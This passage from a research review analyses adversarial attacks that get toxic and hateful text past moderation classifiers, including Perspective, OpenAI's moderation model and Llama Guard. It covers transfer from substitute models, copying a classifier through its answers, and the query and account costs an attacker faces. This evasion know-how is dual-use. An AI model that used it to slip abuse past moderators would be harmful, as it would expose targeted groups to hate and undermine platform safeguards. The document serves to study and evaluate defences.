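|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original tweets) | 61 | 69 | 66 | 68 | 54 |
| NULI | near 0 | 28 | 33 | 34 | 30 |
| vradivchev | 33 | near 0 | 33 | 40 | 32 |
| MIDAS | 44 | 34 | near 0 | 42 | 35 |
| Perspective | 41 | 33 | 36 | near 0 | 37 |

When the substitute and the target were the same model, recall fell almost to zero. With a different target, recall in this table fell by 17 to 41 percentage points. Across all versions of the attack, including some that chose words or replacements differently, the drop ranged from 11 to 46 points. The attack is therefore much weaker without access to the target, but it can still reduce recall seriously.

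NULI was the best substitute and MIDAS was the worst. Rusert and colleagues attribute NULI's success to BERT's ability to use context. Another classifier, vradivchev, also uses BERT but was less effective than NULI, and they suspect this is because it removes common words such as "the" before processing a tweet.

In this experiment, a shared source of training data made little difference to how well attacks transferred. The three research systems were all trained on tweets from the competition. Recall fell by an average of 31 points when one of them was the substitute for another, and by 29 when Perspective was either the substitute or the target.

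Some attacks may have transferred because the replacements actually made the tweets less offensive. If the program swaps an insult for a harmless word, any good classifier should stop flagging the tweet, whatever data it was trained on. This would still count as a successful transfer in the experiment.

The attacker might not have needed a substitute. Rusert and colleagues also tried an earlier attack that replaces 40% of the characters in a tweet with lookalikes, without consulting any model. It lowered recall by 53 or 54 points on average, more than any of the attacks that used a substitute. But a simple program that restores ordinary letters cut the loss to 13 points or less, though it can't undo the replacement of whole words.

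The researchers repeated their attack on a newer set of tweets, where it lowered the classifiers' recall by 33 to 69 points from initial values between 82% and 99%. They also trained versions of NULI and MIDAS on Reddit comments labeled by whether moderators had removed them. Attacks built on one of these models lowered the other's accuracy by 25 to 42 points. One of the edits misspelled a politician's name, which suggests that the models had learned to associate the name with removal.

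### Deleted tweets as an archive of flags

Rusert and colleagues also tried to learn from Twitter's past moderation without losing any posts of their own. They identified 13 million tweets that had disappeared from the site and discarded those that the research classifiers or the word list recognized as offensive, which left 8.5 million. They expected some of these to be offensive tweets that software had missed but users or moderators had later caught. Such tweets would contain disguises that had already worked against software.

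If they were right, the collection is an archive of past flags that attackers can study without risking their accounts. But tweets also disappear for other reasons, such as when an author regrets a joke, notices a typo or closes an account. The researchers acknowledge that some of the tweets may have disappeared for reasons they don't know, and they don't estimate how many. An attacker would have a very large number of weak signals.

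The researchers used the archive to adjust the program's measure of word similarity. For each of 59 offensive words, they listed the 20 closest alternatives and found the first that Perspective did not treat as offensive. Its average position was 11th before the adjustment and third afterwards. The adjustment had evidently moved some alternatives that evade Perspective closer to the words they replace.

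This hardly improved the attack. The average fall in recall grew from 22 to 26 points against NULI and stayed at 37 against vradivchev, but shrank from 32 to 29 against MIDAS, from 29 to 27 against Perspective and from 21 to 16 against the word list. The adjusted replacements may have been easier for readers to understand, but these figures don't measure that.

The filtering also broke the rule that the attacker never queries the target. To discard the tweets that NULI, vradivchev, MIDAS and the word list recognized, the researchers used millions of outputs from four of the five classifiers they later attacked. They left Perspective out of the filtering because of its query limits, so it provides the only fair test for an attacker without access. In that test, the archive made the attack slightly weaker. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the weak flagging signals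 that Kurita's group described, and it gives little reason to think they help much.

### Tests on moderation services

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger transfer test on newer systems. They used 25 versions of published attacks to alter toxic comments and tweets until they fooled one of three classifiers the researchers had trained themselves. After removing poor-quality examples, they tried about 54,500 of the altered texts on four moderation systems, including NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit they used with the language model GPT-3.5. The table shows how many toxic texts each system missed.

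| System | Jigsaw comments, original | Jigsaw comments, altered | Tweets, original | Tweets, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails | not reported | 8.9% | not reported | 7.3% |

Zhu and colleagues report the miss rates for altered texts as attack success rates, which can be misleading without the miss rates for the originals. OpenAI's service missed 21.7% of the altered Jigsaw comments, but it missed slightly more of the originals. The paper says that altering the texts raised the miss rate, which is wrong in this case but right for the other five pairs of figures.

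Even these pairs aren't a clean before-and-after comparison, because the quality check removed altered texts that no longer seemed toxic, while the originals weren't checked this way. The altered set may therefore contain more obvious toxicity. If so, the edits have a larger effect than the table shows.

Llama Guard's miss rate rose by 33 and 41 points, and Detoxify's by 27 and 18. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's public data, as were two of the three classifiers that Zhu and colleagues used as substitutes. Llama Guard, a general language model adapted for moderation, has much less in common with the substitutes, yet it was more vulnerable. Its high miss rate on the original comments suggests that it was already classifying many of them with low confidence, or that its policy doesn't cover ordinary rudeness.

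NeMo Guardrails missed very few altered toxic texts but raised many false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues altered harmless texts to make classifiers flag them by mistake, NeMo Guardrails flagged 60% of the Jigsaw comments and 50% of the tweets. OpenAI's service flagged 33% of the comments and 2% of the tweets.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, seem at first to contradict these results. They altered texts using full access to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, then tried the successful ones on Llama Guard 2. At most 15% fooled it, compared with 80.5% for attacks built on Llama Guard 2 itself. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call the transfer negligible.

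But these totals combine toxic texts altered to look harmless with harmless texts altered to look toxic, and an evader cares only about the toxic ones. Among the toxic texts in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, 31% to 42% of the attacks transferred. That is close to the increases Zhu and colleagues measured for the original Llama Guard. On Jigsaw comments, the rate was only 1.8% to 3.1%, but 92% of the comments Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to alter were already harmless, so this rate is very weak evidence about evasion.

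GPT-3.5 and the first two versions of Llama Guard are several generations behind current models, and attacks built on small BERT classifiers may transfer less often to newer moderators.

### One attempt without queries

In *Q-FAKER*, the attacker gets one attempt and cannot query the target classifier. The attack keeps the first half of a message and uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write a new second half. At each step, the substitute's gradient steers GPT-2 towards words that should mislead a classifier. The substitute is GPT-2 plus one extra layer with about 1,000 trained parameters, so it takes little compute to train.

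The same method can evidently transfer well on one task and hardly at all on another. Against BERT classifiers, its success rates were 54.6% and 43.3% on two sets of sensitive information, but only 5.1% and 0.7% on two sets of spam.

Toxicity was one of the tasks used to test Q-FAKER. On Jigsaw comments, it beat all the rival methods, including a character-changing attack that succeeded 8.1% of the time. On a corpus of hateful and offensive tweets, it scored about 2.7 points below a rival that had used the same corpus in training.

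The attacks compared with Q-FAKER were limited to ten queries to the target, while Q-FAKER used none. Most of them start by testing every word, so they ran out of queries before they could do much else. Their near-zero success rates therefore don't show that Q-FAKER is better than a query-based attack with a realistic query limit.

An attacker can also use several substitutes in case one is a poor match for the target. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines four models in different proportions, on the assumption that at least one mixture will resemble the target. For each mixture, the program replaces more words than the attacker's limit allows, then restores the original words where the replacements helped least. It prioritizes candidates that still fool the substitutes after another word changes. This helps address the instability that Demontis and colleagues described, because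 a candidate that depends on one exact wording is probably exploiting a quirk of the substitutes.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on news and on reviews of films and local businesses, but not on toxic text. It fooled Alibaba's commercial sentiment service on 64.1% of reviews and Google's on 75.3%, while an older attack that also combined several models fooled them on 18.6% and 16.5%. An attack counted as successful if any of ten candidates worked. Someone who tried this on a social network might be flagged nine times before succeeding, and would be flagged ten times for each message that failed.

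### Why a poor classifier can be a useful substitute

Successful transfer is puzzling because toxicity classifiers do badly on datasets they weren't trained on. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) describes a comparison of four datasets in which F1 fell by 2 to 30 points when a classifier was moved from one to another, and a separate test in which it fell by more than 30. If a model trained on one dataset struggles to recognize hate speech in another, an attack built on that model might also be expected to fail against a classifier trained on the other dataset.

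Researchers have found that classifiers generalize poorly because datasets differ in vocabulary and in how they define and label hate speech. In the cross-dataset test in *Improved two-stage hate speech classification for twitter based on Deep Neural Networks* (2022), only about half of the 18,367 distinct words in the new data had appeared in training. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that datasets may share too few words, or that different kinds of hate speech may have different telltale features.

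A substitute can generalize poorly and still produce attacks that transfer, as the two logistic regressions from earlier show. With only the words A, B and C, there are seven possible comments, ignoring word order and repetition. The target flags all of them except B alone. The substitute flags only the four that contain A, so it generalizes poorly in the sense that it misses a third of the comments the target flags. But hiding A gets all four of those comments past the substitute and two of them past the target.

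Both problems arise because the substitute gives C almost no weight. It misses comments that are toxic because of C, and the attacker leaves C in place when it appears alongside A. Poor generalization therefore limits transfer, but only for comments with words like C. If most abusive comments rely on a few common insults that every classifier detects, most attacks can still transfer.

Some evidence suggests that abuse divides roughly this way. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments reached an overall F1 of 0.90 on tweets, which is excellent for a new dataset, but it was poorly suited to sexist and racist tweets. None of the main topics in the Wikipedia data was strongly connected with sexism or racism. An attacker who trained a substitute on those comments could probably disguise general insults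 quite well, but would get much less help with a sexist remark that contains no swearing.

The usual tests of generalization also penalize mistakes that don't hinder an attacker. For example, F1 falls when a classifier flags harmless texts, but an attacker whose substitute does this only disguises a few words unnecessarily.

Poor generalization in the target can even help the attacker. A word-level target whose vocabulary lacks half the distinct words in a new dataset is unlikely to recognize a deliberate misspelling either. The attacker therefore benefits from the weight both classifiers give to well-known insults and from the words missing from both vocabularies.

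The choice of public corpus still matters. *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets* (2024) compared ten datasets by training a classifier on each and testing it on the other nine, and performance varied with the training data. An attacker could try several corpora, but without access to the target they could not tell which one suits it best.

More public data may not reveal words like C, especially if their weight comes from a platform's own rules or users. *LLMs and Finetuning* (2023) describes an earlier study that combined nine hate speech datasets and concluded that a classifier needs at least some examples from a dataset to do well on it. To find out what one platform's classifier has learned, an attacker probably needs examples labelled by that classifier.

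## Substitutes trained on the target's own answers

An attacker who can submit texts to the target classifier can record its answers and train a substitute on those instead of on public labels. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built substitutes this way for three hate speech classifiers. The substitutes matched their targets' answers on 93% to 96% of ordinary texts, but attacks prepared on them got past the targets only 21% to 50% of the time.

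### Copying a classifier through its answers

Researchers call this method model extraction or model stealing. The copy imitates the target's behaviour but has different weights and often a different design.

The attacker's texts don't have to make sense. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019) copied BERT models for tasks such as question answering by submitting random sequences of words. A few hundred dollars' worth of queries produced copies that did only slightly worse than the originals. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) copied models that classify reviews by sentiment and articles by topic. They estimated that the queries would cost between $7 and $520 at Google's prices.

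Relevant texts do help, especially when the attacker has few queries. One of He's targets identified the topic of blog posts with 97% accuracy. A copy trained on its answers to about 7,100 product reviews reached 88%, and a copy trained on its answers to as many news articles reached 83%. With a tenth as many texts, accuracy fell to 37% for the copy trained on reviews and 18% for the one trained on news.

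The target can answer with scores or decisions, and Liu and colleagues list training a substitute as one use of scores. A study by He and colleagues compared substitutes trained on each kind of answer. The researchers then used the substitutes to choose which words to misspell and measured how often the misspelled texts fooled the target.

| Target's task | Copy's accuracy, from scores | Copy's accuracy, from decisions | Attacks that fooled the target, from scores | Attacks that fooled the target, from decisions |
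|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 85.3% | 84.6% | 48.6% | 40.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 94.1% | 93.7% | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| News topics | 90.5% | 90.0% | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Blog topics | 88.2% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

Without the scores, the attacks' success rate fell by 8 to 15 percentage points, while the copies' accuracy fell by less than 3. Hiding a site's scores therefore makes a copy less useful to an evader, even though the copy is still almost as accurate on ordinary text.

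### The HateBench experiment

Shen's group asked six language models to say good, neutral and harmful things about 34 identity groups, then labelled the 7,838 resulting texts by hand and judged 3,641 of them hateful. The three targets were Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and TweetHate, a downloadable RoBERTa model trained on 13 collections of tweets. For the first two, the researchers used the score for hate against identity groups rather than a score for general rudeness.

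To build the copies, they took 7,282 texts, half hateful and half harmless, and set aside a fifth for testing. They trained BERT and RoBERTa models on the targets' answers to the remaining 5,800 or so.

Those answers were probably labels rather than scores. Shen and colleagues allow their attacker to see both, but they say that the "returned labels" served as the training answers. This is uncertain because their training formula penalizes the squared difference between the copy's output and the target's answer, which would also work with scores. If they did use labels, He's results suggest that scores would have made the copies more useful for attacks.

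The researchers then picked 120 hateful texts that all three targets flagged. Their strongest attack, TextFooler, ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, then replaces the most influential with words of similar meaning until the classifier stops flagging the text. With access to the target's scores, TextFooler succeeded about 97% of the time, using an average of 207 to 329 queries per text.

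Shen and colleagues say that most queries go towards finding the influential words. But the texts in their collection average 66 words, and ranking that many takes only 67 queries, so TextFooler must use most of its queries to try replacements.

Two other attacks needed fewer queries. An attack that edits characters succeeded 73% to 78% of the time with 82 to 126 queries. An attack that has a language model rewrite the whole text succeeded 82% to 94% of the time with 11 to 19 queries, though the rewriting often removed the hate.

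To attack through a copy, the researchers ran TextFooler until the copy stopped flagging the text, then submitted the result to the target once.

| Copy | Target | Agreement on ordinary texts | Success against the copy | Success against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Perspective | 95.5% | 99.2% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | OpenAI | 93.6% | 95.6% | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa | TweetHate | 95.5% | 96.6% | 49.6% |
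| BERT | Perspective | 95.0% | 100% | 37.8% |
| BERT | OpenAI | 93.3% | 100% | 25.4% |
| BERT | TweetHate | 93.3% | 98.3% | 20.8% |

Using the copy's gradients as well helped very little, raising success against the targets by between 0.2 and 4.5 points.

### The cost of building the copy

The figure of one query per text excludes the roughly 5,800 queries used to build the copy. Against Perspective, attacking 120 texts directly would take about 39,500 queries and succeed on about 116. Attacking them through the RoBERTa copy would take about 5,900 queries, including those for training, and succeed on about 57. The direct attack would therefore use roughly 340 queries per success, and the copy 105. The copy's advantage grows with the number of texts, but a direct attack would be much better for someone with only one text to send.

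An attacker can train the copy on fewer of the target's answers, but the attacks then succeed less often. Attacks through a RoBERTa copy of TweetHate succeeded 23.3% of the time with 100 labelled texts, 47.1% with 4,000, and 49.6% with the full training set. The first 100 answers gave the attacker almost half of the final success rate, and the last 1,800 or so added only 2.5 points.

All of this assumes that the attacker can query the service without being penalized. On a social network, the attacker would have to post the training texts, about half of them hateful. That could draw around 3,000 flags, enough to use up more than 400 accounts at seven violations each. Even the 100-text version would draw about 50 flags. Copying the classifier is therefore practical mainly when a site uses a public scoring service, or when the attacker can submit texts somewhere without posting them.

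### Why agreement doesn't guarantee transfer

A copy that agrees with its target 95% of the time may still be a poor predictor of whether an attack will work on the target. In the HateBench results, agreement varied by only about 2 points, while success against the target varied by almost 29 points.

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) measure a copy's fidelity by how often it agrees with the target on a chosen kind of input. They point out that altered inputs are the relevant kind for someone preparing an evasion attack, but Shen and colleagues measured agreement on unaltered texts.

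Two classifiers can agree on every unaltered text for different reasons. Suppose the invented insults "blorp" and "zindle" always appear together in the texts that the attacker submits. The target and the copy are both logistic regressions with a baseline of −2 and a threshold of 0.5. The target gives "blorp" a weight of 1 and "zindle" a weight of 3, while the copy has learned a weight of 3 for "blorp" and 1 for "zindle".

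| What the classifier can read | Copy's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both insults | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Neither insult | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Only "zindle" ("blorp" hidden) | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The two models agree on every text the attacker submitted, because none of those texts contains one insult without the other. The attacker concludes from the copy that "blorp" matters most and disguises it. The disguised text gets past the copy, but the target still flags it. The attacker could have discovered the difference by also submitting texts with one insult removed, though this would have taken more queries.

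The way an attack searches for edits makes this problem worse. Suppose an attacker tries 100 versions of an insult, and the target would flag all of them. The copy correctly flags 95 and misses five. The attacker will choose one of those five, because only those seem to work, and the attack will fail to transfer even though the copy agrees with the target on 95% of the versions.

Many attacks on the copy also work on the target because the two make some of the same mistakes. But TextFooler stops at the first text the copy gets wrong, even if the target classifies it correctly.

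He and colleagues also found that copies with similar accuracy differed in how well their attacks transferred to the target. They used one type of BERT model to copy six different news classifiers, and the copies were all between 89% and 91% accurate. The share of attacks that fooled the target ranged from 28% to 48%, and was highest when the target was the same type of BERT model as the copy.

A similar match between copy and target may explain the best result in HateBench. TweetHate is a RoBERTa model, and attacks on it succeeded 49.6% of the time using a RoBERTa copy but 20.8% using a BERT copy. TweetHate and the RoBERTa copy share a design, although Shen and colleagues say that their copies differ in design from the targets.

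Chance in training also affects whether an attack transfers. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), which isn't specific to text, compared two substitutes that differed only in their random initial weights. Of the attacks that fooled at least one target when prepared on at least one of the substitutes, the two substitutes agreed on only 27%, or 14% when the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer. The study concludes that an attacker can't realistically predict whether a specific altered example will transfer, even with full knowledge of the target's design and training data.

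### A replication with a fairer sample

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the attacks and found that Shen's group had used two different thresholds for OpenAI's model. When choosing the original 120 texts, the group counted a text as flagged if it scored above 0.055, but an attack succeeded if the score fell below 0.37. Six of the texts already scored below 0.37 before anyone altered them. The sample also had too few texts from language models with their safeguards bypassed, 83% rather than 95%.

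Becker and colleagues drew a new random sample of 120 texts using the same thresholds as the attacks. Direct attacks on Perspective and TweetHate succeeded about 6 percentage points less often on this sample than on the original. The ranking of the attacks hardly changed, and TextFooler still succeeded 88% of the time against Perspective and 99% against TweetHate.

The threshold mismatch probably explains only a small part of that fall, although Becker and colleagues argue that a few borderline texts could account for all of it. Direct attacks succeeded about 81% of the time on the new sample, so replacing six of its texts with guaranteed successes would raise the average by only about 1 point. The mismatch also involved OpenAI's model, whereas the 6-point fall was for the other two targets, whose thresholds had not changed.

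The original success rates for OpenAI's model fit totals of 113 or 114 texts rather than 120, which suggests that the software skipped the six texts instead of counting them as successes. The original sample may have been easier to attack for other reasons. Becker and colleagues found that the fall was statistically significant across 12 comparisons, but these comparisons reused the same two sets of texts, so one unusually easy sample could have affected them all.

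Attacks through copies succeeded 21% to 52% of the time on the new sample, almost the same as before. Retraining the copies sometimes affected success more than changing the texts did. On the original 120 texts, switching to the new RoBERTa copy of TweetHate raised the success rate from 49.6% to 59.7%, or to 63.9% when the attack used gradients. But on ordinary text, the new copy agreed with TweetHate 94.3% of the time, slightly less than the original copy's 95.5%.

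With about 120 texts, chance can easily move a success rate near 50% by 9 points in either direction. The difference between the original results through RoBERTa copies, 47.1% for Perspective and 49.6% for TweetHate, therefore means very little. The gap between the RoBERTa and BERT copies of TweetHate is much too large to attribute to chance, and it appeared again in the replication.

### A slightly sturdier OpenAI model

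OpenAI had replaced its moderation model by the time of the replication. Becker and colleagues attacked the new model using the original texts, again with a threshold of 0.37.

| Direct attack on OpenAI's service | Success against the older model | Success against the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 72.8% | 71.1% |
| Character and word edits | 83.3% | 77.2% |
| Synonyms from a dictionary | 90.3% | 86.0% |
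| TextFooler | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| TextFooler, leaving the names of groups alone | 95.5% | 82.5% |
| Rewriting the whole text | 93.9% | 92.0% |

Becker and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 5 points, but that figure averages the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, and one went the wrong way. The average fall in success was about 4 points, and roughly half of it came from the restricted version of TextFooler. That was still the most useful improvement, because replacing the name of the targeted group can turn a hateful text into one that a classifier should not flag.

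The two models may also use the 0-to-1 scale differently, so the same threshold could be stricter for one than for the other. An attacker who can see the newer model's scores can still evade it easily, since even the weakest attack succeeded 71% of the time.

When the attacks were built using copies, their success rate against OpenAI's service fell from 32.7% to 27.4% with RoBERTa and from 25.4% to 22.1% with BERT. These drops represent about six and four texts, respectively, and retraining a copy can cause changes at least that large. Becker and colleagues also generated a new collection with a partly different set of language models, on which the rates were 40.2% and 32.1%. These results don't clearly show that the newer model resists copying better.

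### The limits an ordinary user meets

Becker and colleagues worked within quotas similar to those of free accounts. They sent Perspective one request per second and OpenAI's service at most 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per minute. Under these limits, TextFooler took 321 seconds per text against Perspective, compared with 38 in the original experiment, and 349 seconds against OpenAI's service, compared with 61. The original experiment must have used a higher quota.

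These limits slow direct attacks but make copying more attractive. At one request per second, an attacker could collect 5,800 answers from Perspective in about 97 minutes. After training the copy, they would need about six seconds per message. For 120 messages, the queries and attacks would take under two hours, plus training time, compared with almost 11 hours for direct attacks. Attacks using the copy would still fail for more than half of the messages.

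Copying saves no time when the attacker can already run the target. In the original experiment, a direct attack on TweetHate took 1.8 seconds per text, and an attack on its RoBERTa copy took 2.0. Anyone can download TweetHate, so an attacker wouldn't need to copy it, and the results on it are only a rough guide to what might happen with a private classifier.

### How much the extra answers help

The HateBench copies learned behavior specific to their targets. Perspective's answers matched the human labels on only 82% of the texts, so a substitute that reproduced those labels perfectly would have agreed with Perspective at that same rate. The copies agreed with it about 95% of the time, which means they had learned many of its mistakes.

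It's less clear that training on the target's answers made the attacks more successful. In the earlier *White-to-Black* experiment, attacks made with a substitute trained only on public labels removed Perspective's toxic label from 42% of comments. Attacks made with the HateBench copies, which were trained on thousands of Perspective's answers, had success rates of 38% and 47%. The comparison is very rough because the experiments used different texts, edits, thresholds and versions of Perspective, but it shows no sign of a large benefit.

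The copies in HateBench also had an advantage that a real attacker may not have. The 120 attacked texts came from the same collection as the training texts, and the same six language models wrote both from the same prompts. Shen and colleagues don't mention removing the attacked texts from the training data. If those texts stayed in, the copies would have been trained on the target's answers to about 96 of them. An attacker could get the same advantage by submitting planned messages to a public service in advance. But a copy trained on machine-written statements about identity groups might be much less useful for insults that people write to each other.

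Shen and colleagues did not measure how much of the 21% to 50% success rate depended on the targets' answers. They already had human labels for all of these texts, so they could fairly easily have trained a second set of substitutes on those labels, run the same attacks, and compared the results.

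## Whether the altered text is still toxic

An altered text counts towards the attack success rate even if it is no longer toxic, as when a program turns "you are a blorp" into "you are a baker". In studies where people read the altered texts, they still found most misspelled insults toxic, but they often found that rewritten insults no longer were.

### What has to survive

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an altered text valid if people would still give it the original label, and natural if it reads like something a person would write. An evader mainly needs validity. "You are a bl0rp" looks odd, but its target will still feel insulted. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the similar example of people who download an illegally shared PDF. They know that somebody has altered the file but don't care,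 as long as they can read it.

We can correct a success rate for texts that are no longer toxic:

true success rate = share of altered texts that evade × share of those that are still toxic

The second share has to be measured only on texts that got past the classifier. Suppose 60 of 100 altered insults evade it, and 40 of those 60 are still insulting, as are all 40 that it flags. The true success rate is 40%. Multiplying the 60% that evade the classifier by the 80% of all altered texts that are still insulting gives 48%, which is too high because the edits that remove an insult are also the most likely to get a text past the classifier.

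### Why similarity scores can't settle it

Many attack programs use a sentence encoder to help preserve meaning. The encoder turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and the program rejects an edit if the vectors for the old and new texts point in directions that are too different.

Altered text can pass a similarity check even though it is no longer toxic. Zhu and colleagues give an example from a family of attacks that required a similarity above 0.84, in which a comment calling the people running Seattle incompetent was changed to call them capable. Encoders can score opposites as similar because they learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. In a long comment, changing one word also has little effect on the similarity score, even if that word was the only insult.

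Somebody also has to choose the similarity threshold. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two word-replacement attacks preserved the meaning of reviews, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70, both well below the 4 they thought an attack should reach. When they tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgment and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

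*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported much better ratings. Judges rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average for film reviews was 0.91. Morris and colleagues object to asking about similarity because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words. The objection seems right, since "you are a blorp" and "you are a baker" differ by one word but only the first is an insult.

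Word replacement often changes the meaning of reviews even when people do it by hand. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words in reviews to try to fool a sentiment classifier. Independent raters judged that only 58% of the successful edits kept the original sentiment.

Altered toxic texts seem to stay toxic more often than altered reviews or posts keep their original sentiment. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) ran twelve attacks on three classifiers and had five crowd workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts that had fooled their target classifier. The workers scored toxicity or sentiment from 1 to 5, and the median score determined whether a text had kept its original label. About 81% of the abusive texts were still toxic, while 48% to 52% of the texts in the three sentiment collections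 kept their original sentiment.

One likely reason is that abusive comments often contain hostility beyond the few words a program edits, whereas changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a short review. The problem may therefore be less severe for toxicity than the discouraging results from film reviews suggest. The 81% may even be slightly too low. The workers didn't rate the unaltered texts, so some of the other 19% may be comments they wouldn't have called toxic even before the edits.

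### Checks on misspellings and replaced words

Kurita and colleagues took 200 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic, and had ten native English speakers rate 80 comments each. Two people rated the original of each comment and two others rated the altered version, so no rater saw both versions of the same comment. The researchers averaged each pair of ratings and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether raters tended to find the originals more toxic. They found no significant difference at the 1% level and concluded that the edits were unlikely to remove the toxicity.

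But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The 100 harmless comments had little toxicity to lose, so a drop would be hard to detect in them. A strict 1% significance level is sensible when claiming an effect, but it also makes a real difference easier to miss.

Kurita and colleagues also say that the original seemed more toxic 14% of the time, which would be 28 of the 200 comments. They don't say how often the altered version seemed more toxic. Suppose it did for 14 comments and the rest were ties. A simple test that counts only which version seemed more toxic would give a split at least this uneven about a 2% chance of arising by luck, so the result would not be significant at 1%. Yet the edits would have made twice as many comments seem less toxic as more toxic. If all 28 were in the toxic half, more than a quarter of the toxic comments would have seemed less toxic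 after the edits.

To show equivalence, the researchers would have needed to choose the largest loss they considered acceptable and show that the ratings ruled out a larger one. The ratings also covered altered comments in general, not specifically those that got past a classifier.

The human check in *White-to-Black* has a clearer baseline. Five annotators saw 150 sentences, some toxic, some harmless and some toxic with altered characters. They marked 89.8% of the original toxic sentences as toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones. If the three groups were the same size, each percentage rests on about 250 judgments. If those judgments were also independent, the data are consistent with either no true drop or a drop of seven or eight percentage points.

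The annotators rated sentences from a different version of the attack than the one used against Perspective. The rated version needed an average of 8.6 character changes to fool the researchers' own classifier, while the version used against Perspective needed about 5, so the texts sent to Perspective were probably easier to read. If the ratings also held for those texts, the success rate against Perspective would fall only from 42% to about 41%.

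Rusert and colleagues tested whole-word replacements, which should be riskier. Three crowd workers judged the readability of each of 50 altered tweets, and the majority decided. They found 70% easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals. Other workers compared the two versions and judged that 62% of the altered tweets kept their full meaning, 34% kept part of it and two tweets kept none. (The paper gives the last figure as 2%, but two out of 50 is 4%.)

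These workers didn't rate whether the tweets were still offensive. One tweet in the middle group had "threat" changed to "approach", along with several insults. A tweet can lose part of its meaning and remain abusive, so the share that stayed offensive could be well above 62%, but it can't be worked out from these ratings.

### Correcting the HateBench results

Shen and colleagues tested whether altered texts were as hateful as the originals. Three of the researchers checked 450 altered texts, 30 for each combination of five attacks and three targets. They counted a text as equally hateful if it was still hateful and targeted the same identity group. Across the three targets, 71% to 100% of the texts with character or word edits met this standard, compared with only 35% to 44% of the texts rewritten by a language model.

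The percentages don't all fit a total of 30. For example, 76.0% could be 19 out of 25. The researchers apparently counted only the texts that had evaded the classifier, which is exactly the share that the correction needs. For Perspective, the results are:

| Attack | Evaded | Of those, still equally hateful | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 0.782 | 0.760 | 0.59 |
| Character and word edits | 0.849 | 0.846 | 0.72 |
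| Synonyms from a dictionary | 0.933 | 0.714 | 0.67 |
| TextFooler | 0.966 | 0.733 | 0.71 |
| TextFooler, leaving the names of groups alone | 0.852 | 0.954 | 0.81 |
| Rewriting the whole text | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.29 |

TextFooler, the strongest word-level attack before the correction, falls from 0.966 to about 0.71 (0.966 × 0.733). Rewriting falls from 0.824 to about 0.29 (0.824 × 0.348). It looked slightly better than character edits before the correction but is easily the worst attack in the table afterwards.

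These figures assume that the small rated sample is representative of all the texts that evaded Perspective. If TextFooler's 73.3% means 22 texts out of 30, the usual margin of error puts its corrected rate between about 0.54 and 0.83. For rewriting, the range is roughly 0.15 to 0.45. Rewriting is therefore very probably worse than TextFooler, but the order of the other attacks could easily be due to chance. The researchers did the rating and knew what the experiment was for.

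The automatic similarity scores would have been a poor guide to whether the altered texts were still hateful. Against all three targets, the misspelled texts scored lower on similarity than the texts with dictionary synonyms, yet a slightly larger share of them stayed equally hateful. Against Perspective, the misspelled texts had a similarity score of 0.79 and 76% stayed equally hateful, compared with 0.84 and 71% for the synonym texts. For each target, the difference in hatefulness amounts to only about one text, but the results suggest that a misspelling can disrupt an encoder's output more than a reader's understanding.

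Nobody rated the texts that Shen and colleagues altered using copies of the targets. TextFooler changed 19% of the words when it used the RoBERTa copy of Perspective and 12% when it attacked Perspective directly, so the texts altered using the copy were probably less likely to stay hateful. If 73.3% of them stayed hateful, counting only those as successes would lower the success rate from 47.1% to about 35%, and the real figure may be lower.

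### When the classifier is right

Most of the word-edited texts that failed the check had lost the name of the group they attacked. Group names strongly affect a hate speech classifier's score, so an attack that looks for influential words often replaces them. When Shen and colleagues stopped TextFooler from replacing group names, fewer texts evaded the classifiers, but 95% to 100% of those that did were as hateful as the originals. After the correction, the restricted attack does better than the unrestricted one against all three targets.

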